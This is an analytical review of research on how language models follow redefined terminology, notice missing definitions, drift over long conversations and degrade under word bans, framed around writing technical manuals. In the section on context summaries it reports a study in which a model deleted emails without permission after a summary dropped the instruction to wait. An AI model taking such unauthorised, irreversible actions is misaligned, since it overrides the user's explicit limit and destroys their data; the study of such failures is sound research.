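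The evidence for a general effect of size is also weaker than it looks from the percentages. Each percentage is based on 15 questions, so the difference between 33% and 53% is three questions. A model that can't work out the Earth's surface area can't give the old answer either, so anchoring is almost bound to increase somewhat with ability. But this doesn't explain the whole increase. For swapped constants, the smallest Llama could normally get 8 questions right and gave 3 anchored answers, while the largest could normally get 11 right and gave 8 anchored answers.

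A more basic objection is that the test can count a reasonable answer as a mistake. Redefining π as −10 doesn't change the size of the planet, so a sensible person might still give the measured surface area, but the test scores that answer as anchored. The hardest questions therefore partly measure whether a model treats a redefinition as changing a symbol or the world.

Listing the old answer among the multiple-choice options raised anchoring in the largest Llama from 53% to 93%. Multiple-choice tests of how a model reads a manual may therefore show more mistakes than the model would make when answering in its own words.

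#### Redefined logic circuits

Thota, Rafatirad and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Ignore Definitions*, used material closer to technical documentation. Their 30 short tasks on logic and digital circuits included some that redefined an operator or component. Claude Haiku 4.5 and ChatGPT-5.2 Pro got 86% of the redefinition tasks right, and Gemini 3 Pro got 71%. Those percentages fit one and two errors in seven tasks, so they show that such errors happen but are little help in estimating how often.

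In Boolean logic, AB normally means "A and B", and A + B means "A or B". One task defined AB as A + B and asked the models to simplify AB + A′B, where A′ means "not A". Under the new definition, the expression becomes A + B + A′ + B, which is always true because either A or A′ must be true. ChatGPT and Gemini both answered B, which is correct only under the usual definition. Claude followed the new definition there, but in another task it rejected a nonstandard definition of a NAND gate and used the textbook one. A model that did this with a real specification would disregard the manufacturer's description of its own part.

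### Holding a definition against other text

Besides definitions, prompts for real documents may include an old manual, a customer's email or a sample procedure, any of which may use the redefined words in their ordinary senses. In *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026) studied the smallest case, one redefinition followed by one sentence.

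One paper tested Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a 14-billion-parameter model from 2024, on 870 ordered pairs made from 30 common words. The prompt told the model to interpret one word as if it were the other, then asked it to complete a sentence whose natural ending was one of the two words. The paper's example pair is "mouse" and "letter". The figures are averages over all the pairs.

The model applied the redefinition when it was told to interpret "letter" as "mouse". The probability that it would end "The cat chased the tiny gray" with "letter" rose from nearly 0% to 59%, while the probability of "mouse" fell from 18% to 2%.

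Goworek and Dubossarsky then placed a sentence between the redefinition and the completion, without saying how it related to the redefinition. Such a sentence had little effect on the completions on its own, but after a redefinition its effect depended on how the two were related.

| Redefinition | Later sentence | Relation | Effect on the redefinition |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Letter" means mouse | "The letter eats crumbs" | Reinforcing | Preserved |
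| "Mouse" means letter | "The letter eats crumbs" | Contradicting | Reversed |
| "Letter" means mouse | "The mouse eats crumbs" | Competing | Reversed |
| "Mouse" means letter | "The mouse eats crumbs" | Compatible | Weakened |

In the reinforcing case, the sentence uses "letter" where a mouse belongs, just as the redefinition requires. The completions hardly changed.

In the contradicting case, the same sentence follows the opposite instruction. The model should use "mouse" for a letter, as in "She put a stamp on the envelope and mailed the mouse", but the sentence about crumbs implies that "letter" is the word for a mouse. The probability of "mouse" fell sharply and that of "letter" rose, much as if the instruction had been reversed.

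In the competing case, the model had learned to call a mouse a "letter" and was then given an ordinary sentence that called a mouse a "mouse". That sentence made "mouse" the preferred word again, even though it didn't give "letter" a new meaning.

In the milder, compatible case, the redefinition makes "mouse" a word for a letter, and the sentence uses "mouse" for the animal. Both can be true because a word can have two meanings. The model became less likely to use "mouse" for a letter, but "letter" did not replace it.

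The general pattern held when the team tried four other wordings of the instruction on 56 pairs. Even with the one that applied the redefinition "for the rest of this conversation", the reversals shifted the words' probabilities by roughly 30 to 50 percentage points.

It is debatable how many of these reversals are mistakes, because the model was told how to interpret a word but tested on which word it writes. A person told to read "letter" as "mouse" might reasonably still call the animal a mouse. Goworek and Dubossarsky acknowledge this difference. The model also had to answer without first writing out any reasoning, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment on a leading 2026 model.

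If the pattern carries over to manuals, the competing case is the main concern. It resembles a style guide that introduces "isolation valve", followed by a page from the old manual that still says "shut-off valve". The compatible case resembles a definition of "isolate" followed by an instruction to "isolate the work area with barriers". Correcting the terms in old text before adding it to the prompt would remove the conflict in both cases.

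### Noticing that a definition is missing

Wu and Xiao begin with a distribution agreement that defines "Trademarks" as only the names listed in its Exhibit A. A different clause requires the distributor to report any unauthorized use of the Trademarks to the manufacturer. According to the answer key, this duty doesn't cover another company's confusingly similar name that isn't in the exhibit. GPT-5.6-terra answered incorrectly when it saw only the reporting clause, but correctly when it also saw the definition.

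The answer key is open to argument, because trademark law generally also protects a mark against confusingly similar names, and a court might count such a name as unauthorized use of a listed one. The example is still useful because the reporting clause doesn't show that the contract has narrowed the term, and only the capital letter indicates that a definition exists.

A model can easily end up without the definition it needs, because many systems search a long document for passages related to the user's question and show the model only those. In Wu and Xiao's experiments with contracts, the relevant definition was among the retrieved passages only 29% to 44% of the time.

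#### Familiar words cause the most errors

Wu and Xiao invented vocabularies for a trading desk and a restaurant group to measure the problem under controlled conditions. Some terms were common words with new meanings, some were made-up words, and some were words that kept their usual meanings. The models answered four-option questions about passages that used these terms, without seeing the definitions.

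| Type of term | Questions | Errors, DeepSeek V4 Flash | Errors, GPT-6-astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common word with a new meaning | 156 | 44.2% | 36.5% |
| Invented word | 158 | 25.3% | 12.7% |
| Word in its usual meaning | 142 | 14.8% | 4.2% |

Guessing would have been wrong 75% of the time, so both models worked out a good deal from context. But they did worse on familiar words with new meanings than on words they had never seen. Readers can tell that they need more information to understand an invented word, whereas a familiar one has an obvious, wrong interpretation. This is a reason for someone drafting a standard to coin a distinctive term instead of narrowing an everyday one.

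A second model would be a poor check on the first. DeepSeek also failed on 78% of the items that GPT-6-astra got wrong, compared with the 29% expected if their errors were unrelated.

#### Stable errors and weak warnings

Asking a model the same question again does not always expose a wrong answer. Wu and Xiao tested DeepSeek V4 Flash on 761 questions about the invented vocabularies. The model first gave what should be its most likely answer to each question, and 229 of these answers were wrong. It then answered each question ten more times with random sampling. For 93 of the 229 errors (41%), all ten samples repeated the same wrong answer. Taking the majority answer left 142 errors (62%) in place. It left 65% in place for common words with new meanings and 43% for words in their usual sense, though the 43% is based on only 21 errors.

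The exact rates are uncertain. In another 61 cases where the first answer was wrong, all ten samples were right. This is hard to explain if the first answer was the most likely one and both runs worked the same way.

The model's confidence was no better as a warning of wrong answers. Wu and Xiao measured warnings with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen right one. A perfect warning scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. The table covers DeepSeek V4 Flash on the 456 questions from the earlier table.

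| Warning sign | All questions | Common words with new meanings |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement among ten samples | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| Low stated confidence | 0.62 | 0.46 |

For redefined words, both results are statistically indistinguishable from chance. The model was about as sure of its misreadings as of its correct answers.

Jev, a model from TypeSafe AI that reports its own confidence, did only slightly better. It scored 0.64 on the invented vocabularies without definitions and 0.82 with a short explanation of each term. Jev also made far fewer errors with the explanations, so the remaining errors may have been easier to detect. Either way, its reported confidence was least useful when a definition was missing, which is when a user would most need it.

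#### Filling in what the prompt leaves out

Ejaz, Peña and Herbold, in *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026), asked models whether definitions of software terms were correct, after removing part of some definitions to make them wrong. Every model accepted 69 of the altered definitions. Both models that reason before answering accepted another 78 that at least one non-reasoning model rejected.

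The written reasoning suggests why. One altered definition of a standby component omitted the condition that the primary component has to fail first. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 restored that condition from background knowledge when it restated the definition, then judged the incomplete version correct. The 78 cases were selected because the reasoning models did worse on them, so they don't show that reasoning is harmful overall. But a reviewer that fills in a missing condition without reporting it is of little use for checking a manual, because the mechanic will read the incomplete version.

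Thota and colleagues found a similar habit in their circuit tasks. In one task, the models had to work out "A and B" where A was ½, a value that ordinary Boolean logic doesn't allow. Claude asked for clarification, ChatGPT gave several interpretations, and Gemini assumed a different system of logic and answered ½. Some models can therefore recognise a gap, at least when it is as obvious as this one.

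### What supplying the definition repairs

The obvious remedy is to give the model the definition. Wu and Xiao compared three versions of it: the document's own wording, a paraphrase a model wrote from the source, and an explanation the answering model wrote from its own knowledge. Besides the invented vocabularies, they used glossaries from Reddit communities and the documentation of a cryptocurrency exchange. The figures show DeepSeek Flash's accuracy.

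| Questions | No definition | Model's own explanation | Paraphrase of the source | Original wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented vocabularies (761) | 69.9% | 70.8% | 94.9% | 96.6% |
| Reddit glossaries (851) | 65.7% | 61.6% | 79.0% | 93.2% |
| Exchange documentation (250) | 67.2% | 74.0% | 76.0% | 94.0% |

Asking the model to explain the term first fixed 86 errors on the invented vocabularies but caused 79 others. It helped so little because the explanation contained the same assumption as the wrong answer.

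The original wording did best throughout, but its advantage over a paraphrase may be exaggerated. Question writers, whether people or models, tend to reuse phrases they have read, and the models that wrote the Reddit and exchange questions had seen the original entries. The writer of the invented-vocabulary questions had not, and on those questions accuracy with the original and the paraphrase differed by less than two percentage points. Shared words may have helped there too, since choosing the option with the most words in common with the paraphrase would give the right answer 69% of the time. On 180 questions without such clues, the original definition still raised accuracy from 61.7% to 91.1%.

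#### Contracts

The gain was much smaller on real contracts. Wu and Xiao had GPT-5.6-terra answer 1,500 questions about defined terms from CUAD, a public collection of 510 commercial agreements. Giving the model the contract's definition raised accuracy from 78.7% to 84.0%. This corrected 163 of the 320 initial errors, but 83 answers went from right to wrong. Some of the changes in both directions may be ordinary variation between runs.

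The model would score higher than 78.7% on a typical selection of these questions, because the team deliberately included many difficult ones in the sample. The team estimates an error rate of 13.2% over the full set of 6,529 questions, compared with 21.3% in the sample.

One reason for the modest improvement is that contract definitions often depend on text found elsewhere. A definition that limits "Products" to the items in an exhibit is of little help without the exhibit. In one reviewed case, the published contract had redacted it. Wu and Xiao had a model label the 157 remaining errors. It attributed 53 to the ordinary meaning prevailing over the contract's definition, 39 to faulty questions, and most of the rest to missing or insufficient information. They caution that these labels don't establish the true causes.

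Results were far better on a separate set of 671 contract questions built around the definitions. Accuracy rose from 77.2% without the definition to 90.3% with a paraphrase and 98.2% with the contract's wording. Providing a definition therefore seems to work very well when it settles the question. Many of the errors in the larger set probably come from questions that depend on more than the definition, or that have no sound answer.

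#### Defects in the answer keys

The last possibility is serious because language models drafted most of the questions and answer keys. Wu and Xiao had two other models check 20 questions from each set against the sources. Both models supported the key for 18 of the invented-vocabulary questions and 13 of the contract questions, but for only 5 of the exchange questions and 3 of the Reddit questions.

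One author then reviewed 27 of these 80 questions, most of them chosen because the checking models had disagreed. The author upheld the answer key in 10 cases, judged 14 questions invalid or not well enough supported by the source, and rated 3 as borderline. Six of the 14 were about contracts. One offered only the placeholders A, B, C and D as options. Another treated a removal as compulsory when the contract merely allowed it. In a third, the key listed user guides among the rights the contract did not grant, although the contract expressly granted rights to documentation.

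The review focused on doubtful questions, so it can't provide an error rate for the whole set. Removing the 14 bad questions barely changed the AUROC results, but most of the other answer keys remain unchecked. The 84.0% is therefore a rough estimate of how well GPT-5.6-terra reads contracts with definitions, and it could easily be too low. The invented vocabularies provide the study's strongest evidence because they have the soundest answer keys.

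It is also unclear how often the problem arises in ordinary work. On two existing public tests, adding definitions made almost no difference. It changed the score for finding clauses in contracts by at most 0.3 points, and accuracy in judging what a contract implies by at most 1.1 points. Finding clauses depends on what a clause says, and seldom on whether a particular case falls within a defined term.

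#### Finding the risky questions in advance

Wu and Xiao also offer a way to build a harder test. A small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, reads each question without the definition, and software calculates

R = 1 − p(correct answer | question without the definition)

where p is the probability that the small model gives to the answer in the key. If it gives the correct option 10%, R is 0.9 and the question is probably a trap. This score predicted DeepSeek V4 Flash's errors on the invented vocabularies with an AUROC of 0.85. In the contracts, the two highest of five risk bands contained 23% of the questions and about 66% of GPT-5.6-terra's estimated errors.

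The score can be calculated only when the correct answer is known, so it can't be used to warn users as they ask questions. It also predicts errors on words in their usual sense, so it measures general difficulty. A company could still use it to decide which questions about its own manuals to give to an expert.

### Using a definition that the model should ignore

Models can also follow a supplied meaning too readily. In *Are These Programmers Ripe Enough to Eat?* (Wu, Court and Elsner, 2026), nine models translated Mandarin sentences into English after the prompt gave a familiar noun a new meaning, such as "apple" for the word that normally means "programmer". The study covered 150 nouns and introduced the new meanings in five ways. The table gives the share of translations that used only the new meaning, averaged over the nine models.

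| How the prompt introduced the new meaning | Translations that used it |
|---|---|
| With an instruction to ignore any new rule | 59.7% |
| As a rule in a language game | 71.7% |
| As part of a newly documented variety of Mandarin | 77.5% |
| As a bare dictionary entry | 82.0% |
| With an instruction to use it even against standard Mandarin | 84.5% |

Seven of the nine models used the new meaning in most translations even when told to ignore it. That prompt was odd, since it stated a new rule right after an instruction to ignore new rules. But the intended reading is clear enough, and a person would be unlikely to translate "programmer" as "apple".

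Word frequency made a modest difference. The models used the new meaning in 70.9% of translations for the most common nouns and 79.0% for the least common. This fits the idea that models associate common words more strongly with their usual meanings. It also suggests that everyday words like "check" or "turn", which controlled languages often narrow, are among the harder words to redefine.

Sentence context mattered more. When the sentence suited the new meaning, such as one about ripeness for "apple", the models used that meaning 85.9% of the time. When it suited the old meaning, such as one about employment for "programmer", they still used the new one 64.3% of the time. In a second experiment, where both meanings fitted the sentence, the models used the new one 79.6% of the time, so they weren't adopting new meanings only to make sense of strange sentences.

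Changing "means" to "may mean" lowered the overall rate from 75.1% to 57.3%. The rate fell 25 percentage points where the sentence suited the old meaning and 11 where it suited the new one. Tentative wording therefore made the models rely more on context. Such wording suits a glossary entry that applies only sometimes, but a mandatory definition should say "means".

Repeating the definition up to five times in the same place did not help, but changing its position did. Models used the new meaning 86.6% of the time with one copy before the task and another after the sentence to translate, compared with 75.5% with two copies together in the middle. Splitting the copies this way may be worth trying for definitions that later text tends to weaken, but it also increased unwanted use of the new meaning, from 61.9% to 77.8%, when the prompt said to ignore the rule.

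Larger models used the new meanings more often than smaller ones in all four families that allowed a comparison. Stringli and colleagues found that larger models kept using old values, but both results can be true because the tasks require different abilities. The translation task supplies the English word, and the model only has to copy it. The hard questions about constants require a model to recognise that a redefined value enters a calculation that doesn't mention it.

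Reasoning had mixed effects. When told to ignore the new meaning, GPT-5.5 used it in 29% of translations without reasoning and in none with reasoning. With reasoning, it still used the new meaning almost every time in the other four conditions. Reasoning had the opposite effect on two Qwen3 models, which used the new meaning nearly always, whatever the instruction. Wu and colleagues recommend leaving out entries known to be unsuitable instead of including them with a warning. For a manual, that means removing another product line's definitions from the prompt.

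### The weakest ability

The best current models are worse at noticing that a definition is missing than at following one they are given. GPT-6-astra broke a definition in the prompt about 0.2% of the time, but got 36.5% of questions about redefined common words wrong when it had no definition. The two tests use different questions, so the rates aren't directly comparable. But adding a short explanation of each term lowered the same model's error rate over all the invented-vocabulary questions from 18.2% to 1.8%.

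That is not true of every model, since DeepSeek V4.1 Flash often fails to apply a definition even when it is in the context. There is also no good evidence about how well the leading models keep to a definition when other text conflicts with it, because the only study to examine this closely tested one fairly small model from 2024.

The evidence on whether models notice that a term may have a special definition is also indirect. Wu and Xiao's questions had four options, none of which let the model ask for the definition, and the models couldn't search the rest of the document. A model that sees "Trademarks" with a capital letter might look for a definition if it could. A company could test this by giving a model single pages from its manuals and counting how often the model asks what "isolate" means. Until a model passes such a test, it is safer to send the original definition with every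 passage that uses the term, along with any exhibit or table the definition refers to.

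## Does terminology slip over a long document or conversation?

Drift, in the strict sense, means that the error rate per mention rises with position in the text. A model that names a valve correctly on page 1 and wrongly on page 20 may have drifted, or the error may be due to exposure, meaning that the model was equally reliable throughout but had more chances to slip.

Suppose the invented pump manual has 20 pages and names the isolation valve ten times on each. One model uses a wrong name in 0.5% of mentions on every page. Another model's error rate rises steadily from 0.05% on page 1 to 0.95% on page 20.

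| Page | Steady model: errors per mention | Steady model: manuals with no error so far | Drifting model: errors per mention | Drifting model: manuals with no error so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 95% | 0.05% | 99.5% |
| 10 | 0.5% | 61% | 0.48% | 77% |
| 20 | 0.5% | 37% | 0.95% | 37% |

Both models produce error-free manuals 37% of the time, so that figure can't show which one drifts. Writing each page in a separate session would raise the drifting model's share of error-free manuals to about 90%, because every page would have the error rate of a first page, but it wouldn't help the steady model. A test for drift therefore needs to measure the error rate at each position, with similar text and a similar number of mentions each time.

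### Rates by turn

Most of the evidence comes from conversations, because researchers can score each reply separately. In *SEQUOR*, Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) simulated 50-turn conversations with 11 models, ten of them with downloadable weights. They took their rules from real conversations and kept only those that models seldom follow unprompted, such as "Don't use any pronouns". A model judged each reply separately.

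When a single rule applied from the first turn, accuracy fell by 26% on average between turn 1 and turn 50. The accuracy of the best model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, fell by at most 12%. Each turn had one reply and one rule, so the decline can't be explained by later turns offering more chances to break a rule. Part of it may have occurred because the software dropped the oldest turns, including the one containing the rule, when a conversation outgrew a model's context window, the most text it can process at once.

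The largest fall, 63%, came when the user added rules one at a time. This figure is a poor measure of drift because a reply had to satisfy three rules at turn 50 but only one at turn 1.

In the most informative conversations, the rule changed every five or ten turns. Accuracy returned to its first-turn level with each new rule, even at turn 41, and then fell again, often faster than at the start. A long conversation therefore doesn't stop models from following a new rule. Dropped turns are unlikely to explain the fall after each change, since the rule was never more than ten turns old.

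#### A banned word

SEQUOR's averages combine rules about language with rules about style, format and length. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) gives separate results for a banned word, "however". In a scripted session about a faulty web application, the model received eight rules at turn 2 and later had to write a report on the incident. Gamage requested the report as early as turn 5 and as late as turn 25, with 30 sessions for each model and turn. The task was the same each time, so only the distance from the rules varied. The table gives compliance rates for two of the models.

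| Turn of the report | Mistral Large 3, no bullet points | Mistral Large 3, no "however" | Qwen 3.5, no bullet points | Qwen 3.5, no "however" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 73% | 100% | 60% | 100% |
| 10 | 53% | 90% | 37% | 100% |
| 13 | 37% | 97% | 30% | 100% |
| 16 | 33% | 97% | 27% | 97% |
| 20 | 27% | 93% | 20% | 90% |
| 25 | 20% | 100% | 10% | 100% |

Gamage counts the ban on "however" among the rules that decay with distance, but the evidence for this is weak. A second version of the experiment added about 10,000 tokens of tool descriptions. Across both versions and the four models with detailed results, "however" appeared in 7 of about 720 reports at turns 5 to 13 and in 18 of about 720 at turns 16 to 25. Qwen accounts for nearly all of the increase, rising from 0 of 180 reports to 10 of 180. Mistral went from 4 to 6, Nemotron went from 3 to 2, and Gemma never used the word.

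The ban on bullet points probably failed more often than the ban on "however" because incident reports usually contain bullet points. Mistral broke the bullet-point ban in 27% of sessions even at turn 5. It is easy to write a report without "however", and Gamage did not measure how often the models would have used it without a ban. If a model strongly prefers a banned name, its compliance might decline more as it did with bullet points than with "however".

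#### Rules that change along the way

*StateWise* (Varshney and Yadav, 2026) scripted conversations of four to eight turns in which the user added, changed and withdrew rules. Llama 3.1 8B followed 88.7% of active rules at the first turn and 65.3% at the eighth. Some of that drop may be due to the number of active rules, which started at one or two and could rise to three. One type of rule banned a word such as "very", but the model's replies avoided the word about 94% of the time without any ban, so this type is nearly useless for measuring drift.

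The study is more useful on what happens when a rule is withdrawn. The model kept applying withdrawn rules about 11% of the time, and this rate stayed flat as the conversation continued. In another test, Varshney and Yadav gave the model an up-to-date list of rules at every turn. The model followed withdrawn rules 15% of the time when the list contained only active rules, and 38% of the time when the list also named the withdrawn ones under a "do not follow" heading. If a company changes a term halfway through a project, it may be safer to delete the old entry than to mark it as cancelled, at least with a small model like this one.

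### Long documents

There is less evidence about single long texts, partly because models have tended to stop early. He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *On Stable Long-Form Generation*, requested documents of 5 to 500 sections, some with a required keyword in particular sections. Asked for a 100-section story, GPT-4o mini wrote seven sections on average and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote two. Texts this short give a model few chances to break a terminology rule and can't show whether it would still follow the rule much later in the document.

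Those models are from 2024, and newer ones can write far longer texts, as Arize's test with thousands of required words suggests. But nobody seems to have published page-by-page error rates for a prescribed term. Most slips in Vasileva's essays came early, but the essays are too short to show whether terminology slips over a long document.

### Does drift level off?

In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) argue that models' error settles at a stable level rather than growing steadily. At each turn, they measured drift as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between a model's next-token probabilities and those of GPT-4.1, given the same conversation. This divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities match and grows as they differ.

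In one task, models rewrote a passage over eight turns. Each version had to have three bullet points, a formal tone and 100 to 200 words, while the user increasingly asked for conflicting things, such as a personal anecdote. The team describes the change from turn to turn as

D_(t+1) = D_t + g(D_t) + η_t − δ_t

where D_t is the divergence at turn t, g is the model's systematic tendency to move up or down from that level, η_t is random variation, and δ_t is the effect of a reminder. If g raises low values and lowers high ones, the divergence settles around an equilibrium, D*. To estimate it, the team fitted a straight line to the changes:

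D_(t+1) − D_t = a + b × D_t, which gives D* = −a / b

For Llama 3.1 8B without reminders, the line relating the change in divergence to its current level had an intercept (a) of 29.2 and a slope (b) of −1.43, so the predicted change is zero at a divergence (D*) of about 20.4. The line predicts a rise of about 8 from a divergence of 15 and a fall of about 7 from a divergence of 25.

Dongre and colleagues' data support the conclusion that divergence did not build up over eight turns, though eight turns are too few to rule out a slow decline like the one in SEQUOR. They take the negative b as a sign of a force that pulls the model back. But b would be about −1 without such a force if each turn's divergence varied randomly around a fixed average, because an unusually high value is usually followed by a lower one. Four of their six estimates lie between −0.96 and −1.25.

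The team also tested reminders in simulated customer-service conversations, where the model played the customer. Restating the customer's goal at turns 4 and 7 lowered average divergence by 6% to 12% and raised a model judge's ratings from 2.7–2.9 to 3.3–3.4 out of 5. In the rewriting task, reminders lowered the estimated equilibrium for Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1 but raised it slightly for Llama 3.1 70B, from 14.8 to 15.7.

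A stable divergence is only weak evidence that a model is keeping to its terminology. Divergence reflects every word choice, so a change in the name of one valve would barely affect it. It could also be stable while the model regularly gets names wrong.

### Possible causes

A falling compliance rate doesn't show why a model drifts. Five explanations are plausible for the pump manual, and each needs a different test.

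| Possible cause | Test |
|---|---|
| Distance from the rule | Add neutral text between the glossary and the page, and change nothing else |
| Wording copied from a source or user | Put "shut-off valve" in the source for page 2 in one run and for page 20 in another |
| The model's own earlier slips | Correct the names in the pages already written, then have the model continue |
| Variation to avoid repetition | Compare error rates where the previous sentence does and does not name the valve |
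| Loss of the rule in a summary | Check whether the summary still contains the rule |

#### Distance from the rule

SEQUOR's recovery after each new rule fits this explanation, but it also fits the idea that earlier slips cause later ones, because a new rule has no earlier slips. Gamage's extra tool descriptions are closer to a direct test, though they were not neutral text. They made little difference to the use of the banned word, which appeared in 13 reports without them and 12 with them.

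A model that stops using the required terms late in a long document has not necessarily forgotten them. *Dead text or binding clause?* (2026) cites DriftBench, a test in which models correctly restated rules that they were breaking. Asking a model whether it remembers the glossary is therefore a poor way to check whether it is using the terms.

#### The model's own earlier slips

The best evidence for this explanation comes from an arithmetic task. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, had models look up a number at each turn and add it to a running total. They then replaced the models' earlier answers with invented histories containing a chosen share of errors. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100.

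When the history contained no errors, models of over 200 billion parameters were still nearly perfect at turn 100, while smaller models had declined. Greater size did not remove the effect of past errors, but Qwen3 models that reason before answering were unaffected by them, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

The difficulty of each step also matters. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports that models could keep a written counter, adding 1 each time, but failed at the harder task of keeping a running total. Using the approved name for a valve is arguably closer in difficulty to keeping the counter.

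Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with terminology. Past slips could matter more there because models tend to reuse names already in the text. The same tendency could also protect a prescribed term. Gamage suggests that models keep producing required text because each reply that contains it serves as an example, whereas a reply that obeys a ban leaves nothing to copy. Every correct "isolation valve" is such an example, so models may follow a rule that names the approved term for longer than one that only bans "shut-off valve".

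#### Copied wording

Models readily pick up the other speaker's words. *Do language models accommodate their users?* (Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth, 2025) tested 16 versions of Gemma 3 and Llama 3 by having them take over one side of human conversations. In 79% of the comparisons, the models reused significantly more of the previous speaker's words than the original human reply did. Instruction-tuned models generally copied less than models trained only on raw text, but they repeated proper nouns more often than people did.

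None of these conversations had a rule about terms, so they don't show how often copying overrides a glossary. The closest evidence is Goworek and Dubossarsky's finding that one ordinary sentence could reverse a definition. Copying can also look like drift. If a customer first writes "shut-off valve" at turn 15, the model may start using the term then, but it might have done the same if the customer had written it at turn 2.

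#### Variation to avoid repetition

People often learn to avoid repeating a word, but most of the evidence suggests that models have not picked up this habit from human writing. Dahan and colleagues found the translation systems less varied than people, and *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) reports that models talking to each other used a steadily narrower range of words from turn to turn.

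Cao, Go and colleagues (2026) seem to report the opposite in *Temporal Flattening in LLM-Generated Text*. They collected 6,086 documents that 412 people wrote between 2012 and 2024, and had three older models write a text of the same length on the same topic as each document. They then measured how much each author's average vocabulary changed from one year to the next. The models' vocabulary changed more than the human author's in 67% to 80% of the pairs, and in 69% to 90% when the models also received summaries of their earlier texts.

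This is only indirect evidence about mandated terms, because no rule fixed any of the words and the measure can't distinguish a second name for the same thing from a word that belongs to a new topic. For the models, the years are only labels, since each model stayed unchanged and wrote its texts separately. The result therefore concerns differences between documents, not decline within one. It still gives companies a reason to supply the glossary in every session when a model writes a manual over several.

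#### Loss of the rule in a summary

When a conversation approaches the limit of the context window, many systems replace the earlier part with a model-written summary. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, inserted rules into conversations of about 100,000 tokens and found that the summaries kept only 17% of them on average. A newer model, GPT-5.4-mini, kept between 7% and 98%, depending on the kind of conversation. Summaries of shorter conversations kept more of the rules, about 90% at 10,000 tokens in one set.

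Summaries seem to omit rules more often than they distort them. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) tracked 269 rules from real coding sessions and found that summaries contradicted only 3. A missing rule is harder for a user to notice than a distorted one, because the summary may still describe the task correctly.

Wang and colleagues also tested the effect on behaviour. A model reviewed an email inbox under the instruction "don't act until I tell you to". It deleted nothing in 100 sessions before the summary, but deleted emails without permission in 30 of 100 afterwards. In 28 of those 30, the summary had left out the instruction. Repeating the instruction after the summary reduced the number of sessions with unauthorised deletions to 13. In at least one session, the summary had also described the task as deleting emails. Similarly, a summary of the pump manual could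 leave out the rule against "shut-off valve" and use that term for the part, giving the model a wrong name to copy.

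## What does a text lose when a model obeys a ban?

A compliance rate measures how often a model keeps a rule, but not what it leaves out to do so. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model from 2024, obeyed a ban on the word "the" in 99% of its answers. Its explanation of how vaccines work shrank from 402 words with seven numbered steps to a single 55-word paragraph under the ban.

The example comes from Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026). *One Token Away from Collapse* uses the term "constraint-induced response collapse" for cases where a small rule about wording makes a model give a much shorter and less informative answer.

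### Eight bans and seven models

The team wrote 40 questions that call for answers of several paragraphs, such as how to prepare for a job interview or how a compiler works. Seven instruction-tuned models answered each question without a ban and under each of eight bans. The bans covered commas, colons, semicolons, lists, the word "the", a set of five linking words (such as "however" and "therefore") and two combinations. A model judge then compared the answers with and without a ban side by side, in random order, and rated each from 1 to 10 for comprehensiveness.

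The table shows how far the average rating fell for four of the models, with GPT-4o as the judge.

| Ban | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Mistral 7B | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commas | 31.0% | 71.0% | 23.5% | 42.1% |
| Semicolons | 25.6% | 41.5% | 12.8% | 32.6% |
| Lists | 16.8% | 18.4% | 2.8% | 15.4% |
| "The" | 24.2% | 50.7% | 20.4% | 32.0% |
| Five linking words | 22.5% | 36.5% | 16.0% | 27.2% |
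| Average of all eight bans | 25.9% | 48.1% | 17.4% | 31.0% |

The other three models lost 35% to 38%. Llama 3.3 70B lost more than the 8-billion-parameter Llama, so larger models did not necessarily lose less. The paper's headline range of 14% to 48% combines ratings from two judges, with the 14% coming from GPT-4o mini's ratings of Mistral. The percentages measure how far the average rating fell, not how much content was lost. Llama's 25.9%, for example, is a drop from 8.9 to 6.6.

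Banning "the" is much more restrictive than banning a technical synonym. It affects nearly every English sentence, while a writer who can't use "shut-off valve" can write "isolation valve" instead. Of the eight bans, the one on linking words is the closest to a terminology rule, but even it comes with no replacements.

Even mild bans may make a text worse. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues argue that instruction tuning teaches models a few templates for good answers, and that banning a common token stops them from using those templates. But explanations need few semicolons, and banning them hurt Llama's answers slightly more than banning "the". Perhaps these models write less whenever a prompt contains any ban. Banning an irrelevant word, such as "giraffe", would test this, but none of the eight bans did. If any ban does make models write less, a long list of banned terms could shorten a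 manual page that needed none of them.

### Fewer words or fewer facts?

A shorter answer might just be less wordy, and the judge's instructions described very brief answers as poor. The team therefore had GPT-4o list the factual claims in each unrestricted answer and check whether the restricted answer conveyed them in any wording. The check covered eight of the questions and three models, for 192 pairs of answers. On average, the restricted answers conveyed 49.8% of the claims.

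The team's main argument against wordiness as the only explanation is that answers without lists kept 89% of their length but only 58% of their claims. The detailed figures suggest a different interpretation.

| Model | Lists banned: length kept | Lists banned: claims kept | "The" banned: length kept | "The" banned: claims kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.5% | 59.1% | 49.2% | 59.9% |
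| Mistral 7B | 105.5% | 59.2% | 52.1% | 53.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 69.0% | 55.6% | 15.0% | 28.5% |

Mistral's answers without lists were longer than its unrestricted ones but still lacked about 40% of the original claims. The most likely explanation is that two full answers to an open question include different facts. A second unrestricted answer might also share only 60% of its claims with the first, which would make 60% the proper baseline rather than 100%. The team could have measured this overlap because it generated three answers to every question.

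Qwen clearly lost facts when it couldn't use "the", compared with a baseline of 60%. Llama kept as many of the original claims in half the length, as the wordiness objection predicts. It probably still lost some content, because a longer answer can include new facts that aren't counted here.

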